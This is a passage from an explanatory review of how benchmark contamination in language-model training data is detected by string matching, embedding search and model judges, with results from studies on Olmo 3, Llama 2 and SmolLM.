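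The search can also allow a few tokens to differ, as Meta did for Llama 2. The program finds a short exact match and extends it in both directions, skipping over a limited number of mismatches. In the example, the last ten words match exactly, and the program can extend the match back across the changed word to cover the whole item. The number of mismatches allowed may not matter much. When Singh and colleagues raised it from zero to five tokens, the items' scores went up but their order barely changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.978. They suspect this is because the method only allows for substituted tokens. If someone inserts a word, the tokens after it no longer line up with the original.

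### False matches

A benchmark item can match the training text even if its question and answer don't appear there. Some benchmarks ask questions about a passage from Wikipedia or another public source, and the corpus is likely to contain the passage. OpenAI's check for GPT-3 flagged over 90% of the items in three benchmarks of this kind. In every match that its researchers inspected, the corpus contained only the passage, which the model is given during the test anyway, and not the questions and answers.

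Standard formats also cause false matches. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two algebra questions that ask about different theorems but offer the same four options, from "True, True" to "False, True". The list of options is 12 words long if the option letters are counted, enough to trigger a ten-word rule. Code has stock phrases too. *CIDR* (2026) reports removing 907 files from a collection of industrial code because they shared a run of 13 tokens with a benchmark solution. A single routine for splitting a list accounted for 380 of them.

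False matches may also become more common as corpora grow, because a larger corpus contains more stock phrases. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) raises this possibility for a corpus almost five times the size of GPT-3's, and current corpora are more than ten times larger than that one.

Developers reduce the problem in several ways. OpenAI ignored any 13-word run that matched more than ten training documents, since most of these were legal boilerplate or common cultural phrases. *daVinci-Prover* (2026), which describes a theorem-proving model, instead automatically counts a match between formal statements only if they have at least 20 tokens and 80 characters, because short statements are often generic.

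How much false matches matter depends on the purpose of the search. A developer removing text before training can tolerate many of them. The 907 files were only 0.22% of the code collection, and *CIDR* explains that its creators preferred to remove too much rather than too little. But the same false matches could badly distort an estimate of what share of a benchmark a model has seen.

### Misses

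String search also misses reworded copies. Yang and colleagues tested how much a model could gain from training on such copies. They used a strong language model to rewrite the items in three benchmarks without changing their meaning. In one problem, ducks that "lay 16 eggs per day" became ducks that "produce 16 eggs each day". If a string search still matched the new version to the original, they had the model rewrite the item again. They then trained Llama 2 models on the rewritten items, using the related CodeLlama models for programming items, and tested them on the originals.

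| Benchmark | Model size (parameters) | Score before (%) | Score after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7 billion | 45.3 | 82.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 13 billion | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7 billion | 14.6 | 86.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13 billion | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 7 billion | 32.9 | 67.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 13 billion | 36.0 | 81.1 |

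The larger programming model scored well above the 67.0% that GPT-4 scored on HumanEval at the time. Training on translated test items also raised scores. After training on MMLU questions and options in Chinese, the larger Llama 2 scored 80.9% on the English originals. Training on HumanEval solutions in C helped less, raising the larger CodeLlama from 36.0% to 48.2% on the Python originals, but a mixture of five other programming languages raised it to 67.1%.

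Yang and colleagues also measured how well a search for shared ten-word runs could tell copies from unrelated questions. For each of three MMLU subjects, they made 100 pairs consisting of a question and its copy, and 100 random pairs. They scored the search by F1, which combines the share of flagged pairs that are real copies with the share of real copies that are flagged, and equals 1 for a perfect search. When the copies were rephrased or translated, the search scored 0 in all three subjects. With verbatim copies, it scored 1 in sociology, 0.926 in algebra and 0.816 in US history. The US history score means that if the search found all 100 verbatim copies, it also flagged about 45 of the random pairs.

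The zeros are less surprising given that the researchers designed the rewriting process to evade a string search. They show that a paraphrase can escape detection completely, but not how often ordinary paraphrases do. The models also trained on the rewritten MMLU items 16 times, and a single paraphrase among trillions of tokens would presumably inflate a score much less. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that a score can be badly inflated even when a string search finds no matches.

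Anyone can easily disguise a program by renaming its variables or adding lines that do nothing. Some disguises arise by accident. Yang and colleagues found that a public training set contained a function called "sum_all_nums", which does the same job as HumanEval's "sum_to_n" but uses different code. Spiesberger and colleagues found that published pipelines remove very few training examples of this sort.

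Researchers can adjust a search for changes they foresee. *daVinci-Prover* describes replacing each theorem's name with a placeholder, so that a copy under another name still matches. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a collection of web text translated into 36 languages, reports searching the English text for benchmark items before translating it. A search after translation would have missed any items that had been translated into Finnish or Greek.

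*A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) describes copies of test data that have lost or gained material. For example, a corpus might contain the reference summaries from a summarisation test without the articles, and a search for the articles would not find the summaries.

A test problem is harder to classify when it repeats a training problem with different numbers. One GSM8K test question says that when Emil turns 24, he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. A training question has Diane turning 30, with Alex and Allison in place of the father and brother. The same steps solve both problems, but the answers are 50 and 47. The longest run of words they share is "What is the sum of the ages of", so a rule that requires eight matching words in a row would match them, but a ten-word rule would not. The eight-word rule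 would also match any other puzzle that contained that phrase, even if solving it took a different method.

For a model that has seen only Diane's problem, Emil's is a new item but a familiar kind of problem. Missing this pair is therefore a mistake only if the search is meant to tell us whether the kind of problem is new. Yang and colleagues leave open whether such pairs count as contamination.

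### Comparing the rules

Singh and colleagues compared four ways of scoring string matches on the same 13 benchmarks. They used seven models whose training corpora they could search, which were four sizes of Llama 1 and three of Pythia, all old and weak by current standards. The first score is the share of an item's n-grams that occur in the corpus. The second is the share of its tokens that fall inside a matching n-gram, and the third is a variant of the second that allows some tokens to differ. The fourth, which they introduced, is the share of tokens in the longest single match.

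These scores can rank items differently. For example, one 40-token item might have two separate eight-token matches, and another might have a single nine-token match. Each item has 33 runs of eight tokens, two of which match.

| Score | Two 8-token matches | One 9-token match |
|---|---|---|
| Share of n-grams | 6% | 6% |
| Share of tokens | 40% | 22.5% |
| Longest match | 20% | 22.5% |

Nobody had a list of which items were really contaminated, so Singh and colleagues judged each method by its estimated performance gain:

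EPG = (score on the whole benchmark) − (score on the items marked clean)

A method does well by this standard if the model scores noticeably higher on the items the method flags. This assumes that the higher score reflects exposure to those items, but they might be easier.

The longest match did best, finding a statistically significant gain in 54 of the 91 combinations of model and benchmark, while the other methods found one in between 33 and 37. It was also the only method to find a significant gain for GSM8K, the competition problems in MATH, or the short programming tasks in MBPP. It probably did better because it ignores stock phrases scattered through an item, such as "to make every square inch of the", while the other methods add them up.

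Of the lengths tested (8, 10, 13 and 20 tokens), runs of eight worked best on nearly every benchmark. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, 67.9% of items had at least one eight-token match in Llama 1's corpus, but only 33.8% had a ten-token match. The largest model did better on many of the items that the longer runs missed. Ignoring strings that occurred only a few times in the corpus also led to misses.

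No single threshold suited every benchmark. For the largest Llama 1 model, the best threshold for the longest match was 5% of an item's tokens on Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and 22% on MATH. Both are far below the 70% and 80% thresholds in the PaLM and Llama 2 reports, although those reports count matches differently. Singh and colleagues conclude that many developers had underestimated how much contamination raised their models' scores.

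*What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026) used human judgement as the standard for contamination. An existing program had compared 16 post-training collections of mathematics problems with six benchmarks and flagged pairs that might match. Two reviewers labelled 594 of these pairs without seeing the program's scores. They counted a reworded problem as contamination, but not one with changed numbers and a different answer.

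On the part of the sample that Xin set aside for the final test, exact matching made no false matches but found only 7% of the contaminated pairs. A looser rule also accepted pairs that shared half of their 13-grams or had a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.7. It found 30% of the contaminated pairs, and 30% of its matches were false. On the rest of the sample, 82% of its matches were false. All these rules may miss more contaminated pairs than these figures show, because the reviewers saw only pairs the program had already picked out.

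### Verbatim copies

String search is most dependable for finding word-for-word copies, which do turn up in training data. OpenAI found that GPT-3's corpus contained almost all of the Children's Book Test and four benchmarks based on Wikipedia, so it did not report scores on them. More recently, Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in one of Olmo 3's post-training datasets. The Olmo team had reported scores on this benchmark and has since corrected the error.

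Finding no match is also informative about verbatim copies if the search covers all the training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports comparing 1,535 training tasks with 12 groups of benchmarks and finding no shared run of 13 tokens. The highest Jaccard similarity, using runs of five tokens, was 0.006. These results are good evidence that none of the training tasks was a copied test item. The researchers also reviewed the 190 closest pairs for similar meaning, which a string search could have missed, and found no contamination.

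## Searching the training text by meaning

Suppose a benchmark asks for a Python function that finds the volume of a sphere, and the training text contains the same function written in C. The Python and C versions share almost no strings, so a string search would miss the match. A search by meaning has a good chance of finding it, because it compares embeddings, which are close together for texts with similar meanings.

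### How the search works

The searcher first splits the training text into passages, since embedding models accept only a limited amount of text at a time. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity*, by Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues, describes 512-token passages that each overlap the next by 50 tokens, so a sentence cut off at the end of one passage is likely to be whole in the next.

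An embedding model then computes a vector of numbers for each passage and for the test item. The program compares two vectors by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and |a| is the length of the vector a. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries.

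The program keeps the passage vectors in an index so that it can find the nearest ones quickly. Davydov and colleagues retrieved the nearest 100 for each text. Summarising a whole passage in one vector loses detail, so a slower program called a re-ranker then compares the text with each of the 100 passages token by token and reorders them. In one check, it moved the second-place passage to first more than 700 times. It rarely gave first place to a passage from the bottom ten, so a longer shortlist would probably have changed little.

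Embedding search also tends to favour passages in which the relevant information comes early. Davydov and colleagues tested this by searching for a sentence from a known document while shifting the passage boundaries, so that the sentence fell at different points in its passage. The right passage usually ranked first wherever the sentence fell, but its average rank was about one place worse when the sentence came at the end.

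Two texts can have similar embeddings without posing the same problem. Puzzles about trains, for example, may lie near each other even if they need different methods. In the last step, a language model therefore checks whether each shortlisted pair matches. Yang and colleagues proposed this in 2023 to find reworded test questions. Their program retrieved the training items closest to each test item, and a model such as GPT-4 answered "True" or "False" for each pair. The judge in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* uses more detailed labels (copy, paraphrase, leak of the answer, leak of the method, or harmless) and also rates how severe the contamination is.

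Not every search uses all of these steps. Davydov and colleagues did not use a judge because they wanted a degree of similarity rather than a verdict.

### Scoring what a model writes

Davydov and colleagues define the semantic novelty of a text y as its distance from the nearest passage in the corpus C:

novelty(y) = min over d in C of [1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d))]

where φ is the function that turns a text into its embedding. If the nearest passage has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the text, the text's novelty is 0.2. One close passage is enough to give a text a low score, even if it is unlike everything else in the corpus.

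These raw distances are hard to interpret because a distance that would suggest copying in one kind of text may be ordinary in another. The researchers ran their search on human writing from outside the training corpus. Its similarity to the corpus varied systematically with its length and subject, though ideally it would have shown no particular pattern. The variation arose partly because people often write similar things about the same subject and partly because the search is biased.

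They therefore divide each score by the typical score of comparable human writing:

calibrated similarity = (similarity of the model's text) / (median similarity of the human text)

The median applies only to one kind of text and one length. If a 200-token stretch of a model's output scores 24 and the median human stretch of that length scores 20, the calibrated similarity is 1.2. A value above 1 means the output is closer to the training text than human writing usually is.

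This study tested SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public pretraining corpora. One experiment had them continue Reddit posts and academic papers. SmolLM's continuations were about as similar to the corpus as the human originals, and SmolLM2's were slightly more similar. Without a document to continue, the models produced text more similar to the corpus, especially in short stretches. Davydov and colleagues conclude that models draw on their training data over much longer sequences than string-based studies had suggested.

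Other experiments used benchmarks and counted only acceptable answers, since nonsense is unlike anything in the corpus and would score as highly novel. Answers to the school mathematics problems in GSM8K were relatively close to the training text, as expected when there are few ways to write out a solution. Answers were more novel on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, and on a test of rewriting. Smaller SmolLM2 models gave more novel answers than larger ones, although the pattern was less clear in SmolLM.

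Models trained further to follow instructions also produced more novel output than the base models. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, the larger SmolLM2 base model said that it is not harmful, and its answer had a calibrated similarity of 4.88. The instruction-trained version warned of a blockage, and its answer scored 0.51.

That difference arises partly because the researchers indexed the pretraining corpora but not the post-training data. When asked how many people were in its family, the instruction-trained model apologised and explained that it was an AI, a reply that scored 0.52. Davydov and colleagues note that fine-tuning teaches such replies explicitly. The model had therefore probably seen similar replies in training, even though this one was new compared with the pretraining corpus.

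The scores also depend on the choice of human text. With a different set of approved TruthfulQA answers as the baseline, the two instruction-trained SmolLM2 models swapped places in the ranking, but the gap between base and instruction-trained models remained.

All of these results concern the novelty of outputs, not tasks. A model can give an unusual answer to a very familiar question, as with the gum, or a familiar answer to an unusual question. For example, the correct answer to 27 + 62 in base 9 is "100", which is all over the web even though base-9 sums may be rare. To find out whether a task is familiar, the searcher has to embed the problem instead of the model's answer.

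### Duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates of benchmark problems. They define a semantic duplicate as a training example that is worded differently from a test item, where learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. The definition includes training problems that are more general than the test item. For example, one test item asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. A training example asks for the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. Counting each 0 as 1 and each 1 as −1 turns the test item into a case of the training problem.

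The search covered a random 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining mix and all of its post-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. The researchers looked for items from four benchmarks:

- MBPP, a set of short Python exercises
- CodeForces, a set of harder problems from programming contests
- ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles
- MuSR, from which they used the murder mysteries, each with two suspects

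For the two programming benchmarks, they divided the training data into five datasets and, for each test item, kept the closest 0.1% of texts in each dataset. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, then judged up to 100 of these texts per dataset, each paired with the test item. Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, checked the pairs that Flash flagged.

They found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP item and for 76% of CodeForces items. Easier contest problems were more likely to have one. The single closest match was a duplicate for about 90% of MBPP items but only 28% of CodeForces items, so finding the CodeForces duplicates often meant looking past the closest match. They found no duplicates of the MuSR mysteries, and even the closest training texts had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4. For ZebraLogic they found many exact copies, a few semantic duplicates and a lot of much easier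 puzzles.

Only a minority of the programming duplicates restate the test item. Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model sort 1,150 CodeForces pairs and 1,200 MBPP pairs by type. Near-copies, paraphrases and translations into another human or programming language made up 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs. The largest group, at 63% and 43%, was problems that are stated differently but can be solved with the same algorithm. Counting only restatements as duplicates would exclude most of the pairs and would presumably lower the share of items with a duplicate.

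The researchers also reproduced several published ways of removing test items from training data and applied them to the duplicates they had found.

| Method | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's search | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's search | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's search | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's search | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash with shared 13-grams | 0.09% | 0.00% |
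| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

No method removed more than about 6.5% of the pairs from either benchmark. String searches were unlikely to catch problems that share an algorithm and little else, and the Olmo team had already filtered its data with a string search, which may have removed some of the easier cases. Embeddings do not automatically solve the problem, since one method tested on MBPP used embeddings of code with a cut-off of 0.8 and removed only 0.20% of the pairs.

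### What training on duplicates does to scores

To find out whether duplicates affect scores, the researchers split MuSR, ZebraLogic and MBPP in half. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on copies or artificial duplicates of one half and tested it on the original items in both. They also trained it on non-duplicate texts from the corpus whose embeddings were close to those of the test items. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the accuracy on the duplicated half, then on the other half.

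| Training data | MuSR (%) | ZebraLogic (%) | MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 66.0 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 / 87.3 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 |
| Semantic duplicates | 87.5 / 87.9 | 39.2 / 36.2 | 55.1 / 53.6 |
| Similar texts, not duplicates | 68.6 | 22.9 | 48.8 |

(The MuSR duplicates here are new stories in which everything about the innocent suspect has changed. The ZebraLogic duplicates are paraphrases.)

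On MuSR, both kinds of duplicate raised accuracy by more than 20 points on both halves. The model can't have been recalling answers to the half it had not trained on, so it must have learned something about how to solve these mysteries. Texts that were only similar had little effect on accuracy. Some of the gain came from the worked reasoning in the training examples, which Claude Opus 4.5 had written. In a related run with a weaker model as the teacher, accuracy rose to about 82% instead of 87%.

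The model did no better on True Detective, another set of mysteries used as a control. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalisation, meaning that the gains extend to the rest of a benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

On ZebraLogic, training on exact copies raised accuracy, especially on the half of the test that they duplicated. Paraphrases made little difference, and duplicates with shuffled clues, new categories and new wording lowered accuracy by almost 9 points. The researchers suspect that so many changes made the training puzzles too unlike the test. Olmo 3's post-training data already contained about half of the ZebraLogic items, so the "unseen" half included many items that the model had already been trained on.

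On MBPP, exact copies raised accuracy by about 17 points on the items they duplicated and hardly at all on the others, which looks more like recall. Semantic duplicates raised it by 9 points on the duplicated half and 7 on the other half. The standard errors are about 3.4 points, so the gain of 7 could be partly or wholly due to chance. Semantic duplicates also raised accuracy on the control, the programming benchmark HumanEval, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so this gain was not shallow in the researchers' sense.

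The evidence that gains fail to carry over to related tests is fairly weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on True Detective, where guessing would give about 24%, so the mysteries may have been too hard for any improvement to show. The control for ZebraLogic, ARC-Challenge, tests science rather than logic puzzles. HumanEval, the control most like its benchmark, was the only one where scores improved. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that the flat scores on the other two are only weak evidence against transfer.

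In these experiments the models trained on far more duplicates than they would ordinarily meet, so the researchers also estimated a natural rate. About 40% of the MBPP matches in the closest 0.1% of training texts were duplicates. If there were none in the remaining 99.9%, the rate for each test item would be

0.40 × 0.001 = 0.0004

or 4 in every 10,000 texts. This is a long extrapolation from a sample. The researchers compared each item with about 350 million texts, and at this rate 140,000 of them would be duplicates of any given MBPP item. They report finding between tens and a hundred per item, although the judge read at most a few hundred matches for each, so the true number could be much higher.

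They then took 10,000 ordinary post-training examples and replaced 500 of them with duplicates of MuSR mysteries, four for each of 125 items. Duplicates of any one item made up 4 in 10,000 examples, but mysteries of this kind made up 5% of the training data. They trained three base models on this data for ten epochs. The table gives the models' accuracy on the 125 mysteries that had no duplicates in the training data.

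| Model | No duplicates (%) | Semantic duplicates (%) | Exact copies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Semantic duplicates raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, and all three gains were statistically significant. Their effect did not differ significantly from that of exact copies. The evidence is weakest for Olmo 3, which showed no gain after five passes through the data. Part of the later gap arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse.

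This experiment suggests that scores on a mystery benchmark would rise noticeably if such mysteries became as common in training data as elementary programming exercises are now. It does not show that current MuSR scores are inflated. The rate comes from MBPP, whose elementary exercises resemble those in many programming tutorials, while Olmo 3's data appeared to contain no duplicates of MuSR.

Spiesberger and colleagues think their search probably underestimates how common duplicates are. They covered only a sample of the pretraining data, and other developers' corpora are larger and may include many deliberately rephrased texts. They also warn that their controlled experiments adjusted only a small set of added weights, so the effects could differ in full-scale training. They could examine Olmo 3 only because its developers published the data, so it may well be no more contaminated than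 other models. They conclude only that some of the progress on benchmarks may be shallow.

### Cost

Most developers still use string matching, though *K2-Horizon* acknowledges that its search will not find paraphrased or translated test items. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) says that embedding methods require too much computation for large datasets.

Searching by meaning takes a lot of computing, mostly at the start. Embedding the SmolLM corpora took Davydov and colleagues about 8,000 hours on one H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, and the resulting files took up about 20 terabytes. The whole TruthfulQA analysis then took only 1.5 hours on the same kind of chip and 30 hours on ordinary processors.

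Spiesberger and colleagues spent about two days on eight H100s, or 384 chip-hours, computing their embeddings. Nearly all of the embedded text came from the 1% sample of pretraining data, so embedding the full mix with the same model would take roughly 38,000 chip-hours. Few outside researchers can afford this. But training a leading model can take millions of chip-hours, so the expense explains why outsiders work with samples better than it explains why large developers rely on string matching.

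### The cut-off

A searcher who skips the judge has to decide how similar two texts must be to count as a match. Xin tested several cut-offs on the hand-labelled pairs of mathematics problems that had shown how much string matching misses. Each rule flagged a pair if its cosine similarity reached the cut-off or if it passed the looser string-matching rule. These are the results for the part of the sample set aside for the final test:

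| Rule | Flagged pairs that were contaminated | Contaminated pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of at least 0.80 | 16% | 99% |
| Cosine of at least 0.90 | 67% | 88% |
| Cosine of at least 0.95 | 82% | 63% |
| Cosine of at least 0.98 | 70% | 30% |
| Existing pipeline with a model judge | 98% | 98% |

No cut-off did well on both measures. At 0.98, embeddings added nothing to the string matches. Xin had decided in advance to recommend the lowest cut-off at which at least 90% of the flagged pairs in the rest of the sample were contaminated, but no cut-off came close to 90%. In a separate sample of 80 training problems, a cut-off of 0.80 would have removed 59, and at least 52 of those were different problems from the test items. Many of the collections reuse a few templates with new numbers, and embeddings do not separate these variants from true copies.

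A similarity cut-off that works in one search may fail in another. Among Spiesberger and colleagues' programming pairs, 60% to 85% of those with a similarity above 0.8 were duplicates. The two studies used different embedding models, subjects and definitions of a match.

A search that uses a judge still needs a cut-off to select which pairs the judge reads. Xin's figures cover only shortlisted pairs, and Spiesberger and colleagues would have missed any duplicates outside the closest 0.1%. Those duplicates might well include a problem retold as a completely different story.

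### Errors by the judge

The first filter also determines how much the judge's mistakes matter. When Spiesberger and colleagues compared their judge with 190 pairs that they had labelled by hand, it wrongly counted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates as duplicates. Suppose it read 10,000 unfiltered training texts for an MBPP item. At the estimated natural rate, 4 would be duplicates and 9,996 would not. The judge would raise

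0.055 × 9,996 ≈ 550

false alarms, or about 137 for each true duplicate.

Now suppose the search first keeps only the closest 0.1% of texts. Of the 10 that remain, 4 are duplicates and 6 are not, so the same judge would raise an expected 0.055 × 6 = 0.33 false alarms, or one for every 12 true duplicates.

The figure of 137 is probably too high for a real search of unfiltered text. The 5.5% came from near misses, in which the training problem covered part of the test item, and a random web page should be easier to dismiss. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports a much lower rate. The test mixed over 10,000 altered questions, generated from two benchmarks, with a similar number of other texts on the same subjects. The judge caught 87.5% of the altered questions from one benchmark and 79.1% from the other, and wrongly flagged only one of the other texts. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000,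 a judge reading unfiltered text would raise only one false alarm for every four true duplicates.

Mistakes have a larger effect on the share of items with at least one duplicate, because the judge checks many texts for each item. For MBPP, the judge flagged 4.5% of unrelated pairs. If its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among 100 unrelated texts would be 1 − 0.955¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. The stronger model's check should remove many of these false alarms. Also, the closest match alone was a duplicate for about 90% of MBPP items, so the result doesn't depend on reading many matches.

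The CodeForces result depends more on a deep search, which raised the share from 28% to 76%. The judge flagged none of the unrelated CodeForces pairs in the hand-labelled sample, but it flagged 4.3% of those in which the training problem was an easier version of the test item. It missed 30.4% of those in which the training problem was more general. Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because of such misses, but false alarms raise them.

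### What the judge has to look for

A judge's prompt has to define what counts as the same task, and the definition varies even within Spiesberger and colleagues' study. For MBPP, the judge had to decide whether the training problem was the same as the test problem or included it. For CodeForces, the criterion was looser: whether seeing the training problem could help a model solve the test problem. The final check was whether the training problem gave significant insight into a major part of the solution, a weaker condition than being enough to solve the test problem.

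The MBPP prompt also told the judge to ignore any solutions. The judge accepted the sphere function in C as a match, though the function returns the wrong volume because C's integer division turns 4/3 into 1. The training text contains the task, but a model that copied the code would fail the test.

Developers may prefer a stricter standard because they have to delete whatever they flag. The Nemotron team removed a training example only if the judge rated the contamination severe. Across 30 benchmarks, the removed examples matched 6.0% of the questions, compared with 76% and 100% for Olmo 3. The two searches covered different data and benchmarks, so the stricter standard explains only some of that gap.

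Xin's reviewers did not count problems as duplicates if the numbers and answers had changed, so they would not have flagged the two GSM8K puzzles about the ages of Emil and Diane. A judge following the CodeForces instructions would probably have called them duplicates.

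## What a match, or no match, says about the model

Suppose someone searches a corpus for worked sums in base 9, by strings and by meaning, and finds none. They might argue as follows:

1. The search covered everything the model trained on.
2. The matching rule catches any instance of the task.
3. Nothing that the rule passed over could have taught the model the task.
4. So addition in base 9 is new to the model.

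Premises 1 and 2 are enough to show that the training data contain no instances of the task. Premise 3 also rules out the model having learned the task from anything else in the data. For most current models, outsiders can't establish any of the three.

### Training data outside the search

Outsiders often can't search a model's training data because it is private, so they have to search public web text instead. A match there is some evidence that the model saw the text, but finding no match is much weaker evidence that it didn't, because the private corpus may include books, licensed material and synthetic text that never appeared on the public web.

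When the data are public, cost often limits the search to a sample. If a corpus contains k instances of a task at random places and the search covers a fraction f of it, the chance of missing them all is

(1 − f)^k

Spiesberger and colleagues searched 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data. If the full data contained 100 instances, a sample of that size would miss all of them 37% of the time. If it contained 500, the sample would miss all of them 0.7% of the time. Finding no instances in a 1% sample is therefore good evidence that the full data doesn't contain thousands, but not that it doesn't contain a few dozen.

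A small part of the training data can visibly affect a model's performance. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the OLMo 2 family on 210 billion tokens, replacing 0.09% of them with synthetic school mathematics problems. The model became significantly better at such problems than a comparable model trained without them. It also did slightly better on problems that needed more steps than any of the synthetic ones. If a developer put a similar set into private post-training data, even an exhaustive search of the pretraining corpus would find none of it.

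Practice problems for reinforcement learning are even harder to search. During reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The model therefore learns from text it wrote itself, which a published list of problems doesn't include. The problems may also come from a program that generates new ones. A generator that picks a number base at random between 2 and 16 would give a model plenty of practice in base 9, even if the phrase "base 9" appears nowhere in its code.

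Searching only the pretraining data would be enough if post-training mostly brings out abilities that the model already has, and there is some evidence that it does. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025) trained 90 models to follow instructions and compared them with their base models. The trained models' scores correlated significantly with the base models' scores when the base models had worked examples in their prompts. But the choice of training tasks also affected the scores. The main experiments used Llama 2 and a mixture of existing datasets, so they are weak evidence about models that have had long reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. The paper also did not measure what the pretraining data contained.

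### Copies that the rule misses

The second premise fails if the corpus contains instances that the matching rule misses. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this for passages of text in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 33.6 billion tokens and found about 152,000 passages of 50 tokens each that the model could complete word for word when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch.

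The new models, which included smaller and larger ones, could still complete up to 40% of the deleted passages. The researchers checked a random few of the passages the models completed and found near-copies of each. They also tried a much stricter filter, which deleted any 50-token stretch that shared five consecutive tokens with a target passage. The models could then still complete about 1% of the passages, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

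The 40% is a problem for the rule, because the training data still contained near-copies of the passages. As for the 1%, a model that can continue a list of Roman numerals doesn't need to have seen that stretch of the list, so even a perfect rule for finding copies would not have predicted its failure.

A developer could also evade a string search on purpose. Liu and colleagues made up to 2,000 corrupted versions of each of three recent texts and trained existing models further on them. In one experiment, they replaced about half the tokens with random ones, and a model with only half a billion parameters still learned to reproduce the original text word for word. The same method would work for a benchmark's questions and answers.

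### Documents that teach a method

Premise 3 is the hardest to defend, because a model can learn a method from documents that contain no instance of the test problem. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for such documents with influence functions, the method that Dai and colleagues used for grammar. The influence of a document x is

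I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights, f is the log-probability of the model's answer, L is how badly the model predicts the document and H describes the curvature of the training loss. The formula estimates how much more likely the answer would become if training gave the document slightly more weight. It does this without retraining the model.

The researchers ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics questions, such as finding the slope of the line through two points. A document that influenced one slope question tended to have a similar influence on the others, even though the numbers were different. Most factual questions showed no such pattern. The researchers searched the 100 most influential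 documents for each of the 20 slope questions and found formulas or code for calculating a slope for 16 of the questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger. One of the documents was a JavaScript function for finding the equation of a line.

These results cover only 2.5 billion tokens of the pretraining data and none of the post-training data, so the most influential documents may have been outside the sample. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely to change their conclusions, partly because the documents they found were clearly relevant. They also tested the method by deleting the examples it identified as influential from a small model's fine-tuning data and retraining the model. This reduced accuracy more than deleting examples at random.

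For base-9 addition, the equivalent of the pages on slopes might be pages on carrying, number bases and converting between bases. These pages need not contain any base-9 sums, and a corpus with no such pages would be unusual.

Demanding one would also be a mistake. If a model can do a task, something in its training must have helped, so a tester who insists on premise 3 will count as new only the tasks the model can't do. A tester would do better to drop premise 3 and claim only that the published training data contain no worked sums in base 9.

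### From a match to reliance

Finding a problem in the corpus doesn't show that the model relied on it, either. In the Cohere experiment, the 500 most influential documents included the answer for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions, but for its mathematics questions the researchers found the answer only twice. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and none. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers did find intermediate results, such as "7 − 4 = 3", in lower-ranked documents from the sample. The model was trained on these documents but apparently made little use of the results.

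How often a problem occurs in the training data also matters. Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted benchmark questions with their correct answers at random points in the training data. Four copies of a question raised accuracy by about one percentage point by the end of training, and 144 copies raised it by 19. Models forget much of what they see only a few times. The effect was greater in larger models, so a few copies might matter more in a current model. But current models also train on trillions of tokens, which gives them more opportunity to forget those copies.

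Even word-for-word reproduction does not prove that the model relied on a particular document. Tiwari and colleagues applied their test for common phrases to a public set of passages that each occur only once in the training data. They classed around 40% of these as statistically common, meaning the model could probably have produced the ending without seeing that passage.

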